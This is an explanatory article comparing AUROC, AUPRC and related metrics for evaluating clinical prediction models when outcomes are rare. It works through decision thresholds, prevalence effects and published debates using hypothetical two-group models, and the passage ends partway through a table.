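# Choosing AUPRC, AUROC or log-likelihood to compare clinical prediction models when the outcome is rare

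## What does a clinical prediction model output, and how do metrics judge it?

A clinical prediction model estimates the probability of an event from facts about a patient, such as age, symptoms, blood results or a scan. A diagnostic model estimates the chance that a disease is already present, while a prognostic model estimates the chance that something such as sepsis, cancer or death will happen within a stated period. Whether the model is a short regression equation or a neural network, its output is one number between 0 and 1 for each patient. Patients who turn out to have the event are positives, the rest are negatives, and the share of positives in a population is the prevalence. Prevalence can be 1% or less, so that negatives vastly outnumber positives, which machine-learning researchers call class imbalance.

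A metric summarizes a model's performance on a set of patients as a number, which developers use to choose between models. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) reviewed 32 metrics in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. Much of the disagreement about rare events concerns two of them, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who don't. AUPRC also uses only the ranking, but its value depends on the outcome's prevalence. A third metric, the log-likelihood, scores the predicted probabilities themselves. Choosing by a different metric can therefore lead to a different choice of model.

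### From a probability to an action

A clinician who has a predicted probability still has to decide whether to treat, test or wait. Clinicians usually set a decision threshold and give the intervention only to patients whose probability is at or above it.

England's lung cancer screening programme uses predicted risks to decide whom to offer a CT scan. Staff ask people aged 55 to 74 who have ever smoked about their smoking and medical history, and enter the answers into two risk models, PLCOm2012 and LLPv2. Under NHS England's *Targeted screening for lung cancer with low radiation dose computed tomography* (2025), people qualify for a scan if their risk is at least 1.51% over six years by PLCOm2012 or at least 2.5% over five years by LLPv2, unless an exclusion such as severe frailty applies. Modelling studies had supported a threshold of 2.00% for LLPv2, but NHS England chose 2.5% because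 the lower threshold might lead to substantially more scans.

Other thresholds are also low. NICE's *Suspected cancer* (2015), an English referral guideline last updated in April 2026, mostly recommends urgent referral or investigation when a patient's symptoms carry a 3% risk of cancer. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, cite an American guideline that suggests considering preventive drugs once a woman's five-year risk of invasive breast cancer passes 1.66%. If the model is right, a smoker at exactly 1.51% has a 98.5% chance of staying free of lung cancer for six years but still qualifies for the scan.

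### The two-by-two table

Once a threshold is in place, every patient falls into one of four cells.

| | Has the event | Does not have the event |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (at or above the threshold) | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| Not flagged (below the threshold) | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

Four rates come straight from the counts:

- sensitivity, also called recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of patients with the event whom the model flags
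- false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of patients without the event whom the model flags (one minus this is the specificity)
- precision, also called positive predictive value = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged patients who have the event
- prevalence = (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN)

Van Calster and colleagues give real counts for ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Of 894 women due for surgery, 434 had a malignant tumour, a prevalence of 49%. At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX flagged 578 women, 414 of them correctly, and missed 20 women with malignant tumours. Its sensitivity was therefore 95% (414/434), its false positive rate was 36% (164/460), and its precision was 72% (414/578).

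Sensitivity is the proportion of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, and the false positive rate is the proportion of patients without the outcome whom it flags. Nobody knows which group a patient belongs to when the model runs. Clinicians do know which patients were flagged, and precision is the proportion of those patients who have the outcome. All three metrics are calculated at a particular threshold. Raising the threshold lowers sensitivity and the false positive rate or leaves them unchanged. It usually increases precision, but not always.

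### Why precision falls when the event is rare

Precision also moves with prevalence, even when nothing about the model changes. Take a population of N patients with prevalence π. It contains πN positives, of whom the model flags a share equal to its sensitivity, and (1 − π)N negatives, of whom it flags a share equal to its false positive rate. So

TP = sensitivity × π × N

FP = false positive rate × (1 − π) × N

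Putting these into TP / (TP + FP) cancels N and leaves Bayes' rule for a flagged patient:

precision = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + false positive rate × (1 − π))

The table applies the formula to a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, in three populations of 100,000.

| Prevalence | True positives | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40,000 | 2,500 | 94% |
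| 1% | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |

The number of false positives barely changes between the last two rows, because almost everyone is a negative in both, but the number of true positives falls tenfold, so precision falls too. The odds of the event among flagged patients equal the odds in the population multiplied by sensitivity / false positive rate. This multiplier is 16 for this model in all three populations, so the odds among flagged patients are still small when the event is very rare. Even a much better test can have low precision when the disease is rare. *Diagnostic testing in psychiatry* gives the example of a test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity for a disease that affects one person in a thousand. Among 100,000 people, it yields 99 true positives and 999 false positives, a precision of 9%.

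The calculation holds sensitivity and the false positive rate fixed while prevalence changes. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats this as sound for practical purposes, but notes that study design and differences between populations can make both rates vary with prevalence. For instance, a specialist clinic may see more disease than a family doctor does, and more advanced disease, which is often easier to detect. Precision measured in one setting therefore needs recalculating before it is used in another, and the formula gives only a first approximation.

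### Why accuracy fails

Accuracy, the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly, is a nearly useless summary of the table when events are rare. Suppose 100 patients in 10,000 have the event. A rule that predicts no events is right for 9,900 patients, so its accuracy is 99%. The model with 80% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate finds 80 of the 100 positives and correctly classifies 9,405 of the 9,900 negatives, so its accuracy is 94.85%, lower than that of the rule that never finds a case.

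*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) describes how C4.5, a standard method for growing decision trees, often prunes the tree down to a single node when one class is rare. The tree then labels every case as the common class, which is no help if missing a rare case is a serious error.

Accuracy is a poor metric here because it counts a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. Elkan pointed out that a classifier built to maximise accuracy implicitly uses a probability threshold of 0.5. For suspected cancer, that would mean investigating only patients with a more than 50% chance of having it, and no referral guideline sets the threshold that high.

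### What a threshold implies about costs

A threshold carries a judgement about how much worse one error is than the other, and the size of that judgement follows from a short calculation. Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who has the event, compared with leaving that patient untreated. Let H be the harm of treating a patient who does not have it. Treating someone whose probability is p brings an expected gain of p × B and an expected loss of (1 − p) × H. The two balance at the threshold t:

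t × B = (1 − t) × H, so B / H = (1 − t) / t and t = 1 / (1 + B / H)

Dominitz and Manski credit the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer with what appear to be the first formal medical analyses of this kind, published in 1975 and 1980. Elkan derived the same threshold from a table of four losses, one for each combination of predicted and actual outcome, and showed that only one number calculated from the table affects the decision.

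Under this formula, a clinician who acts at threshold t accepts up to (1 − t) / t false positives for each true positive. That is one false positive at a threshold of 50%, four at 20%, nine at 10%, 19 at 5% and 99 at 1%. NICE's 3% threshold implies about 32, and the 1.51% threshold for lung screening implies about 65. These last two numbers are high because the intervention is a referral or a scan, which does little harm compared with a late diagnosis.

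The ratio applies to a patient whose predicted probability is at the threshold, not to all the patients flagged. Using ADNEX with a 10% threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one, but in the 894 women it produced 164 false positives and 414 true positives, about 0.4 to one. The overall ratio was lower because most of the women it flagged had probabilities well above 10%.

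Clinicians may find B and H hard to quantify. In *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024) suggest working backwards from the patient's probability to the ratio of B to H that would justify treatment. Their example is a healthy woman who has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and a 6% chance of developing them. Treating her makes sense only if failing to treat is at least 0.94/0.06, or about 16, times as bad as treating needlessly. A doctor can judge whether it is without putting a number on every outcome, and for this patient the paper recommends waiting.

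The harms of each kind of error differ between patients and between doctors. Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from several countries considered thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable for ADNEX, which is equivalent to accepting from 19 false positives per true positive down to 1.5. The derivation also assumes that the value of each outcome does not depend on the probability of disease. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, argue that this assumption fails when the "disease" is the event that treatment aims to prevent, such as a second blood clot, because the calculation counts the event twice. They derive a different threshold for those cases, which is never higher than the classic one.

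### Rare events and costly errors are different things

The threshold t depends on the ratio of B to H, which describes the decision, and not on prevalence, which describes the population. One disease can call for several decisions with very different ratios. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which doctors may treat even when it is not very probable because delay can kill, with chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion, where they want to be nearly certain. The harms can also be unequal when the classes are balanced. The ADNEX data are 49% malignant, but the recommended threshold of 10% weighs a missed cancer nine times as heavily as an unnecessary operation.

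The confusion affects how developers train models. When an event is rare, they often rebalance the training data by discarding negatives or duplicating positives until the classes are equal. Elkan proved that to make a classifier that cuts at 0.5 act at a threshold t instead, one should multiply the number of negatives by t / (1 − t). At 1% prevalence, equalising the classes by discarding negatives means keeping one in 99, which is the right adjustment only for a threshold of 1%. The developer has therefore set the threshold equal to the prevalence whatever the treatment is, probably without meaning to.

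Elkan advised training on the data as they are and then deciding from the estimated probabilities. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) supports this. It re-examined a range of published clinical prediction tasks and concluded that many gains credited to rebalancing, such as higher sensitivity at a chosen cutoff, can be achieved by moving the threshold of a well-calibrated model, which leaves its probabilities unchanged. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) notes that a single model trained this way can also serve users who weigh false positives and false negatives differently, since each user changes only the decision rule.

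### What a metric can be asked to do

If users will apply different thresholds, a model needs qualities that do not depend on any one threshold. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients with the event above patients without it. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 5% of patients given a probability of 5% should have the event. A model can have either quality without the other. One that gives every patient the prevalence, 1%, is calibrated but does not discriminate between patients, and one that ranks patients perfectly can still give probabilities that are far too high or too low.

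How much each property matters depends on the task. Researchers who compare models before anyone has decided how the models will be used have no threshold to work with, so they need a metric that covers many possible uses or isn't tied to any particular one. Drummond and Holte (2005) observed that a known application often suggests which measure to use, whereas in research the appropriate one "is not so clear". Most of the dispute over AUROC and AUPRC concerns this situation.

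Staff at a hospital that already runs a model at a set threshold want to know how many alerts to expect, how many will be genuine and how many cases the model will miss. The rates from the two-by-two table give them this information directly.

Deciding whether to deploy a model also requires weighing the harms of errors and comparing the model with treating everyone and treating no one. The usual tool is net benefit, which weights false positives by the odds of the threshold and subtracts them from true positives. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the published version of the guidance by Van Calster and colleagues, separates this decision-analytic evaluation from statistical evaluation. The reason given in the 2024 text is that good discrimination and calibration do not establish that a model can aid decisions about surgery.

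### Two models for the same 10,000 patients

To compare the metrics, suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients, of whom 100 have the event, a prevalence of 1%. Models A and B each sort the patients into a high-risk and a low-risk group and give everyone in a group the same probability of the event.

| | Patients | Events | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, high-risk group | 50 | 40 | 80% |
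| Model A, low-risk group | 9,950 | 60 | 0.603% |
| Model B, high-risk group | 2,000 | 90 | 4.5% |
| Model B, low-risk group | 8,000 | 10 | 0.125% |

Each model here outputs only two distinct probabilities, which is enough to make the metrics disagree and few enough to check by hand. Real models output many more. Both models are calibrated, since each predicted probability equals the share of that group who have the event, so any preference between them must come from how they separate the patients. Model A identifies a few patients who very probably have the event but leaves 60 of the 100 cases among the rest. Model B places 90 of the cases in one group, but more than 95% of that group do not have the event.

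The threshold determines which patients each model flags. At 10%, model A flags 50 patients and model B flags none. At 3%, each model flags its high-risk group. At 0.5%, model A flags all 10,000 patients, because even its low-risk group has a predicted risk above the threshold, while model B still flags 2,000.

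## What does AUROC measure, and does class imbalance distort it?

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a model's sensitivity against its false positive rate at every threshold, and AUROC is the area under this curve. ROC curves come from signal detection theory.

The curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that the model flags nobody. The threshold then drops past one patient at a time, from the highest predicted probability to the lowest. If the patient had the event, sensitivity rises and the curve goes up by 1 / (number of events). If not, the false positive rate rises and the curve goes right by 1 / (number of non-events). The curve ends in the top right corner, where the model flags everyone and both rates are 100%.

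Five patients, ranked from highest to lowest predicted probability, might have the outcomes event, non-event, event, non-event and non-event. The ROC curve then goes up by 1/2, right by 1/3, up by 1/2 and right by 2/3. The area under it is 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1 = 5/6, or 0.83.

### Why the area is a probability

Each non-event adds one step to the right, and the curve's height at that step is the share of events that the model ranked above that non-event. The area under the curve is the average of these heights. It therefore equals the share of pairs of one event and one non-event in which the event has the higher predicted probability. The five patients form six such pairs. The model ranks five of them correctly, and its one mistake is to put the non-event in second place above the event in third.

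AUROC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the event than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Van Calster and colleagues note that it also equals the Mann–Whitney U statistic, which is used to compare two groups, divided by the number of possible pairs of one patient with the event and one without.

Patients with the same predicted probability cross the threshold together, so the curve moves up and right at once. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, recommends drawing a diagonal segment for these patients because they have no natural order. Half of the rectangle around the diagonal lies below it, so a tied event and non-event count as half a correctly ranked pair. AUROC is 0.5 for a model that gives everyone the same probability and 1 for a model that ranks every event above every non-event.

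In the hospital with 10,000 patients, the 100 events and 9,900 non-events form 990,000 pairs.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Event ranked higher | 395,600 | 719,100 |
| Tied | 593,800 | 251,800 |
| Non-event ranked higher | 600 | 19,100 |
| AUROC | 0.6995 | 0.8535 |

Model A's AUROC is (395,600 + 593,800 / 2) / 990,000 = 0.6995, compared with about 0.85 for model B. Model B's is higher even though it puts far more pairs in the wrong order, because model A leaves 60% of the pairs tied and each tie counts as half a correct pair.

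Model A's ROC curve climbs to a sensitivity of 40% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, then runs straight to the top right corner. Model B's curve climbs more slowly, reaching a sensitivity of 90% at a false positive rate of 19%. The curves cross at a false positive rate of about 10%, and model B has the higher sensitivity beyond that point. AUROC is the average sensitivity over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%, and model B's sensitivity is higher over about nine tenths of that range.

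Hand warns that comparing areas under ROC curves can mislead when the curves cross, and he expects crossing to be common because developers tend to compare models that perform similarly. He cites a 1998 study that compared classifiers on ten datasets and found a classifier that was best along the whole curve for only one dataset.

### What happens when prevalence changes

Sensitivity depends only on patients with the event, and the false positive rate only on patients without it. AUROC therefore doesn't depend on the number of patients in each class, as long as the distribution of predicted probabilities within each class stays the same. Suppose the hospital had ten times as many non-events, 99,000, and Model A placed the same proportion of them in its high-risk group. At the threshold between its two groups, it would flag 100 non-events instead of 10, but its false positive rate would still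 be 0.1% and its AUROC would still be 0.70. The precision of its high-risk group would fall from 80% to 29%.

In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) used simulations to test whether class imbalance distorts AUROC. They drew scores for negatives from a normal distribution with mean 0 and scores for positives from normal distributions with means of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, to represent three classifiers of increasing skill. Each dataset had 10,000 cases, with one positive for every 1, 9 or 99 negatives, and they repeated each simulation 1,000 times. The classifiers' median AUROCs and their ranking stayed the same at all three ratios, while AUPRC changed drastically.

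The condition about the spread of predictions often fails in practice, because populations with different prevalence also contain different kinds of patients. Suppose the hospital also ran model B on 10,000 healthy young adults, none of whom had the event, and the model put them all in its low-risk group. Its false positive rate at the group boundary would fall from 19% to 10%, and its AUROC would rise from 0.85 to 0.90. The model would be no better at separating the original patients, and the precision of its high-risk group would still be 4.5%.

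Richardson and colleagues found the same effect in real data, where the task was to predict which parts of an antibody bind to its target. Adding or removing negatives at random left AUROC unchanged, but adding copies of the lowest-scoring negative raised it. They argue that AUROC rose because the task became easier, and that imbalance itself has no effect. They give the same explanation for an earlier simulation, in which AUROC rose when events were made rarer by counting only the most extreme cases as positive, because those cases also had higher scores.

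This matters when comparing AUROC values from different populations. A model may have a higher AUROC in the general population than in a specialist clinic simply because the general population includes many people who are obviously healthy. Comparing models on the same patients avoids this problem.

### The charge of optimism

Many researchers nevertheless believe that AUROC is too optimistic when events are rare. Richardson and colleagues trace the idea to a 2006 paper by Jesse Davis and Mark Goadrich, who wrote that ROC curves can give an "overly optimistic view" of performance when one class is much larger than the other. They reasoned that a large increase in the number of false positives may barely raise the false positive rate. For example, 99 more false positives would raise model A's false positive rate by only one percentage point but cut its precision from 80% to 27%.

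Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, simulated datasets with 1,000 positives and either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives. A classifier had the same ROC curve on both, but its precision differed. At one point on the curve, it found 500 positives in each dataset, with 160 false positives in the balanced data (76% precision) and 1,600 in the imbalanced data (24% precision).

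They also built two classifiers, each with an AUROC of 0.8, that differed in how well they ranked the cases with the highest scores. Under the distributions they used, one classifier finds about 32% of the positives at a false positive rate of 1%, and the other finds about 4%. AUROC doesn't show this difference, which matters to anyone who can follow up only the highest-scoring cases.

Saito and Rehmsmeier then re-analysed five programs that search for microRNA genes, which code for small regulatory molecules. One test set had 111 real genes and 13,444 other candidates. The program with the highest AUROC, 0.886, had an AUPRC of only 0.054, while another had an AUROC of 0.772 and the highest AUPRC, 0.106.

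The criticism appeared in clinical journals the same year. In *The precision-recall curve overcame the optimism of the receiver operating characteristic curve*, Ozenne, Subtil and Maucort-Boulch (2015) simulated a diagnostic biomarker at different disease prevalences and compared its AUPRC and AUROC with its predictive values.

Ventura, de Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve*, studied 17,018 adults admitted to 41 Brazilian hospitals with COVID-19, of whom 9.5% needed kidney replacement therapy (dialysis). Their model for predicting this outcome had an AUROC of 0.928, but its precision was 0.539 and its recall was 0.372, so it missed nearly two thirds of the patients who needed dialysis. They concluded that AUROC alone is insufficient when outcomes are imbalanced.

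The precision and recall in this comparison depend on the threshold, which the study set to 0.5 by default. At a threshold of 0.1, the same model had a precision of 0.400 and a recall of 0.837. The table shows roughly what these rates mean for 1,000 such patients, 95 of whom would need dialysis.

| Threshold | Patients needing dialysis whom the model flags | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35 | 30 |
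| 10% | 80 | 119 |

A threshold of 50% makes sense only if a false alarm is as bad as a missed case. Ventura and colleagues describe a hospital without dialysis services, where a missed case could be referred too late. A lower threshold would suit that hospital better. The low recall is therefore mostly a result of the threshold, and the high AUROC was a correct sign that a better threshold was available.

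They also compare the model's precision-recall curve with the wrong baseline, calling the curve "close to random" because it approaches the diagonal of the plot. As Saito and Rehmsmeier explain, a random model's precision equals the prevalence at every level of recall, so chance here is a flat line at 9.5%. A precision of 40% is more than four times that.

### What a high AUROC does not promise

Richardson and colleagues reply that the optimism comes from how people interpret AUROC. An AUROC of 0.93 means that the model ranks a patient who will need dialysis above one who won't in 93% of pairs, whether 9.5% of patients need dialysis or 50% do. Precision does change with the proportion of patients who need dialysis. At the 10% threshold, the dialysis model's sensitivity and false positive rate would give a precision of 86% if half of the patients needed dialysis. AUROC doesn't measure precision,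 so someone who expects high precision from a high AUROC will be disappointed when events are rare.

Saito and Rehmsmeier come close to agreeing, because in their abstract they attribute the misleading impression to an "intuitive but wrong interpretation of specificity", which is the reader's mistake. The two papers report the same simulation result, that the ROC curve does not change while precision falls, but differ on whether this is a defect.

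Van Calster and colleagues write that there are "no grounds to call AUROC misleading", and recommend reporting it in most circumstances for models that predict a yes-or-no outcome. They argue that critics confuse how rare an event is with how harmful errors are, and that a measure of discrimination isn't supposed to include that harm. They also say that no AUROC, however high, shows that a model is useful, whether the outcome is rare or common.

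Ventura and colleagues offer a further argument, that AUROC barely moves when rebalancing the training data changes a model's errors. After one method of discarding survivors from the training data, the gap between the model's sensitivity and its specificity for death fell from 0.230 to 0.043, while AUROC went from 0.945 to 0.941. We would expect this if rebalancing mainly raised the predicted probabilities, so that more patients passed 0.5, and left their order almost unchanged. Moving the threshold could have narrowed the gap similarly. When another method damaged the ranking, AUROC fell to 0.809. Ventura and colleagues call this reduction modest, but the share of pairs in the wrong order more than tripled, from 5.5% to 19.1%.

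The complaint about the top of the list is stronger, because AUROC gives equal weight to all false positive rates, including those at which a user may never operate the model. Richardson and colleagues suggest calculating the area only up to a maximum false positive rate, such as 10%. Over that range, sensitivity averages 43% for model A and 23% for model B, which reverses their order by full AUROC.

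Van Calster and colleagues object that such a limit has no basis in decision analysis, because the false positive rate users can tolerate depends on prevalence and sensitivity. In the hospital with 10,000 patients, a false positive rate of 10% means 990 false positives and at most 100 true positives. If half of the patients had the event, the same rate would mean 500 false positives and up to 5,000 true positives. The partial area is useful only if someone can justify the limit for the population being studied.

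### How the claim spread

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, studied how often papers claim that AUPRC is better than AUROC when classes are imbalanced. They searched by hand and used a language model to help search more than 1.5 million papers, and found 424 that made the claim. Of these, 167 gave no citation for it, and 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. The remaining 122 (29%) cited at least one paper that does.

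The most common wrong citation was Davis and Goadrich (2006), which 144 papers cited as support for preferring AUPRC to AUROC. Davis and Goadrich say that precision-recall curves can be more informative under class imbalance, but they don't say that AUPRC is a better measure than AUROC. An area combines all thresholds into one number, so readers can't use it to look up performance at a chosen threshold, as they can with a curve.

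A poorly cited claim can still be true, but McDermott and colleagues also argue against this one with theorems about which ranking errors each metric penalises most. They also point out that an AUROC that looks too high doesn't affect the choice between two models tested on the same patients, as long as the better model gets the higher value.

In the antibody data, a state-of-the-art model beat a simple one by 0.89 to 0.87 on AUROC and by 0.74 to 0.65 on AUPRC. A critic could say the AUROC gap looks trivial because values for good models crowd together near 1. Richardson and colleagues show that class imbalance didn't cause the small gap, which was the same after they balanced the classes. They also warn against comparing the sizes of the AUROC and AUPRC gaps, because the metrics use different scales.

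### Hand's objection

Hand criticises AUROC on grounds that have nothing to do with rare events. He starts from a clinician who knows the relative cost of a missed case and a false alarm, and who picks the threshold that minimises the total loss. A researcher who doesn't know the costs could instead average that minimum loss over a range of plausible ones. Hand proved that AUROC amounts to an average of this kind. With prevalence π, and with the weights for the two errors adding up to one,

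average minimum loss = 2 × π × (1 − π) × (1 − AUROC)

The problem is that the average weights the costs differently for different models. Each cost ratio corresponds to a threshold probability, and its weight is the share of patients to whom the model gives that probability. Models A and B are calibrated, so their weights come directly from their predicted probabilities.

| | Threshold | Weight | False positives accepted per true positive |
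|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.603% | 99.5% | 165 |
| Model A | 80% | 0.5% | 0.25 |
| Model B | 0.125% | 80% | 799 |
| Model B | 4.5% | 20% | 21 |

Comparing the models by AUROC in this sense means assuming that, in most cases, a false positive matters much less when model B makes it. But the harm of an unnecessary scan doesn't depend on which model recommended it. Hand compares this to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then deciding who is taller from the numbers alone.

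His alternative, the H measure, uses the same weights for every model. It runs from 0 for a useless model to 1 for a perfect one, and unlike AUROC it depends on prevalence. By default, the weights follow a Beta(2,2) distribution, which is symmetric and peaks at a threshold of 50%. H is then about 0.31 for model A and 0.003 for model B, whereas AUROC ranks model B higher. Model B scores so low because it never predicts a risk above 4.5%, and only 2.8% of the weight falls on thresholds below 10%. The default weights are therefore a poor fit for decisions such as cancer referral at a 3% threshold. Hand advises researchers who know something about the relative harms of false positives and false negatives to choose their own weights and report the default result alongside.

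Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) replied to Hand in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*. They noted that his argument doesn't change the ordinary meaning of AUROC, which for every model is the probability of ranking a random event above a random non-event. They also showed that the model-dependent costs arise from assuming that users always pick the best threshold. If users instead set the threshold at the predicted probability of a randomly chosen patient, and all cost ratios are equally likely, the expected loss falls linearly as AUROC rises, with the same distribution of costs for every model.

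This makes AUROC a consistent measure of loss, but it relies on the odd assumption that users pick thresholds at random. Flach and colleagues are right that people often choose poor thresholds, since the best threshold in one dataset may not be the best in the next. However, a clinician who follows a guideline threshold of 3% isn't choosing at random.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) restated the objection without mentioning costs, arguing that beliefs about which probability threshold users will adopt shouldn't change with the model. They accepted one exception. A screening service that can investigate only a fixed share of people will choose those with the highest predicted risks, so its threshold will rightly differ between models. AUROC is then coherent, but it treats every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which they consider seldom if ever appropriate.

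Changing this assumption can change which of the two models finds more events. If the hospital could investigate only 50 of its 10,000 patients, it would find 40 events with model A and about two with model B. If it could investigate 2,000, it would find about 52 with model A and 90 with model B. Model A finds more events at any capacity up to about 1,000 patients, and model B finds more at any larger capacity below the full 10,000.

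## What does AUPRC measure, and how is it calculated?

AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots a model's precision against its recall at every threshold. Researchers usually estimate this area with average precision, a measure common in information retrieval, where only a few documents are relevant to a given search.

The threshold drops past one patient at a time, as it does for the ROC curve. If the patient had the event, recall rises, and so does precision unless it is already 100%. If the patient did not have the event, recall stays the same and precision falls. The precision-recall curve is therefore jagged, whereas a ROC curve never falls. The precision-recall curve ends at a recall of 100%, where the model flags everyone and precision equals the prevalence.

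Average precision is the mean of the precision values at the thresholds that just include each patient with the event. In the earlier example of five patients, the outcomes from highest to lowest predicted probability are event, non-event, event, non-event and non-event. Precision is 1/1 at the first event and 2/3 at the second, so average precision is 0.83. AUROC is also 0.83, by coincidence. Adding 95 non-events at the bottom of the ranking would raise AUROC to 0.995 but leave average precision at 0.83, because only non-events ranked above an event lower average precision.

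Tied patients form a single step. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, write the calculation as a sum over the distinct predicted probabilities:

average precision = sum of (increase in recall at the step × precision after the step)

Models A and B have two steps each.

| | Increase in recall | Precision after the step | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, high-risk group | 40% | 80% | 0.3200 |
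| Model A, low-risk group | 60% | 1% | 0.0060 |
| Model B, high-risk group | 90% | 4.5% | 0.0405 |
| Model B, low-risk group | 10% | 1% | 0.0010 |

Average precision is 0.326 for model A and 0.042 for model B, the opposite order to AUROC.

Average precision is the expected precision when the threshold is set just low enough to flag a randomly chosen patient with the event. Model A's average precision of 33% is an average over these patients, with a precision of 80% for some and 1% for the rest. No single threshold gives model A a precision of 33%.

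### The chance level

A random model's precision equals the prevalence, so the chance level of AUPRC is 0.01 in the hospital with 10,000 patients. The chance level of AUROC is 0.5 at any prevalence. Model A's average precision is about 33 times the AUPRC chance level, and model B's is about four times that level.

In a finite sample, the expected average precision of a random ranking is higher than the prevalence. With one event and one non-event, the two possible rankings have average precisions of 1 and 0.5, so the expected value is 0.75 at a prevalence of 50%. The difference shrinks as the sample grows. Baygin and colleagues put the expected value at 0.011 for 100 events among 10,000 cases.

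The rest of the curve depends on prevalence too. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) illustrates this with two hypothetical groups of patients. Each group has 100 events, but one has 100 non-events and the other has 1,900. The distribution of predicted scores among events is the same in both groups, as is the distribution among non-events.

| | Prevalence 50% | Prevalence 5% |
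|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.934 | 0.934 |
| Average precision | 0.918 | 0.463 |
| True positives at one threshold | 68 | 68 |
| False positives at that threshold | 4 | 76 |
| Precision at that threshold | 94.4% | 47.2% |

False positives are 19 times as numerous in the second group, so average precision falls along with precision.

### Different hospitals and case-control samples

The same model could therefore perform equally well in two hospitals but have an AUPRC of 0.46 in one and 0.92 in the other. Sutariya and Petersen (2025) warn in *meval*, a paper on software for evaluating medical imaging models, that precision-recall curves aren't meaningfully comparable between samples with different prevalence.

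Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026), in *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer*, used blood tests to predict complications in patients with ovarian cancer or multiple myeloma. One outcome was a secondary cancer in the respiratory or digestive organs. Its prevalence was 28% in the ovarian cancer group and 1% in the myeloma group, and average precision was 0.40 and 0.02, respectively. The higher score doesn't by itself show that the model worked better in ovarian cancer, because a random ranking would also have scored 28 times higher there.

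Case-control studies have an artificial prevalence because researchers choose how many patients without the event to include alongside those with it. Suppose researchers kept all 100 patients with the event from the hospital but sampled only 100 of the 9,900 without it, and that the sampled patients fell into each model's two groups in the same proportions as before.

| Average precision | All 10,000 patients | Case-control sample of 200 |
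|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.326 | 0.70 |
| Model B | 0.042 | 0.79 |
| Chance level | 0.01 | 0.50 |

Both AUPRC values rise, and model B overtakes model A because the sampling has removed 99% of the false positives, which were model B's main weakness. AUROC would be unchanged, with model B still higher. A developer selecting by AUPRC would therefore choose model B on the case-control sample but model A on all the patients.

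Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, measured how the class ratio affects AUPRC, using real data with one positive for every 24 negatives. They trained a model on a balanced sample. Its AUPRC was 0.851 on a balanced test set and 0.330 on a test set with the original ratio.

Researchers who know the prevalence in the target population can correct for this by using Bayes' rule to recalculate precision from the sensitivity and false positive rate at each threshold, then redrawing the curve. In the case-control sample, this amounts to counting each non-event 99 times, which restores the original values. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* says this way of predicting the curve "seems not to be well known".

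*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) tested the correction at a single threshold, using a detector from outside medicine. The detector's precision averaged 95.5% in two datasets where positives were common. In a third, with a prevalence of 10.5%, its precision was 18.3%, compared with the 17.7% that Bayes' rule predicted from the sensitivity in that dataset and a calculated false positive rate. The correction works only if both rates are right for the new population.

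### Rescaling against the chance level

A simpler adjustment is to divide average precision by the prevalence, which Lübberstedt and colleagues call the enrichment ratio. A ratio of 1 means chance performance at any prevalence, so readers won't dismiss an average precision of 0.04 when chance is 0.01, or admire one of 0.5 when chance is also 0.5. The adjustment doesn't change how models tested on the same patients rank, because it divides all their values by the same number.

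The ratio still can't be used to compare outcomes with different prevalence, because its maximum is 1 / prevalence, which is 2 at a prevalence of 50% and 100 at 1%. Lübberstedt and colleagues found the highest ratios for the rarest complications. The ratio was 6.1 for myelodysplastic syndromes, a group of bone marrow disorders, and 1.5 for bacterial infections. But 26% of patients had bacterial infections, so even a perfect model would have had a ratio of only 3.8. Fungal infections had a higher AUROC than myelodysplastic syndromes (0.75 against 0.71) but only half the ratio.

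Another option is to subtract the chance level from the AUPRC and divide by the largest possible improvement over chance, so that chance scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. The two methods give the following results for the two invented groups from the validation guide.

| | Prevalence 50% | Prevalence 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.918 | 0.463 |
| Divided by prevalence | 1.8 | 9.3 |
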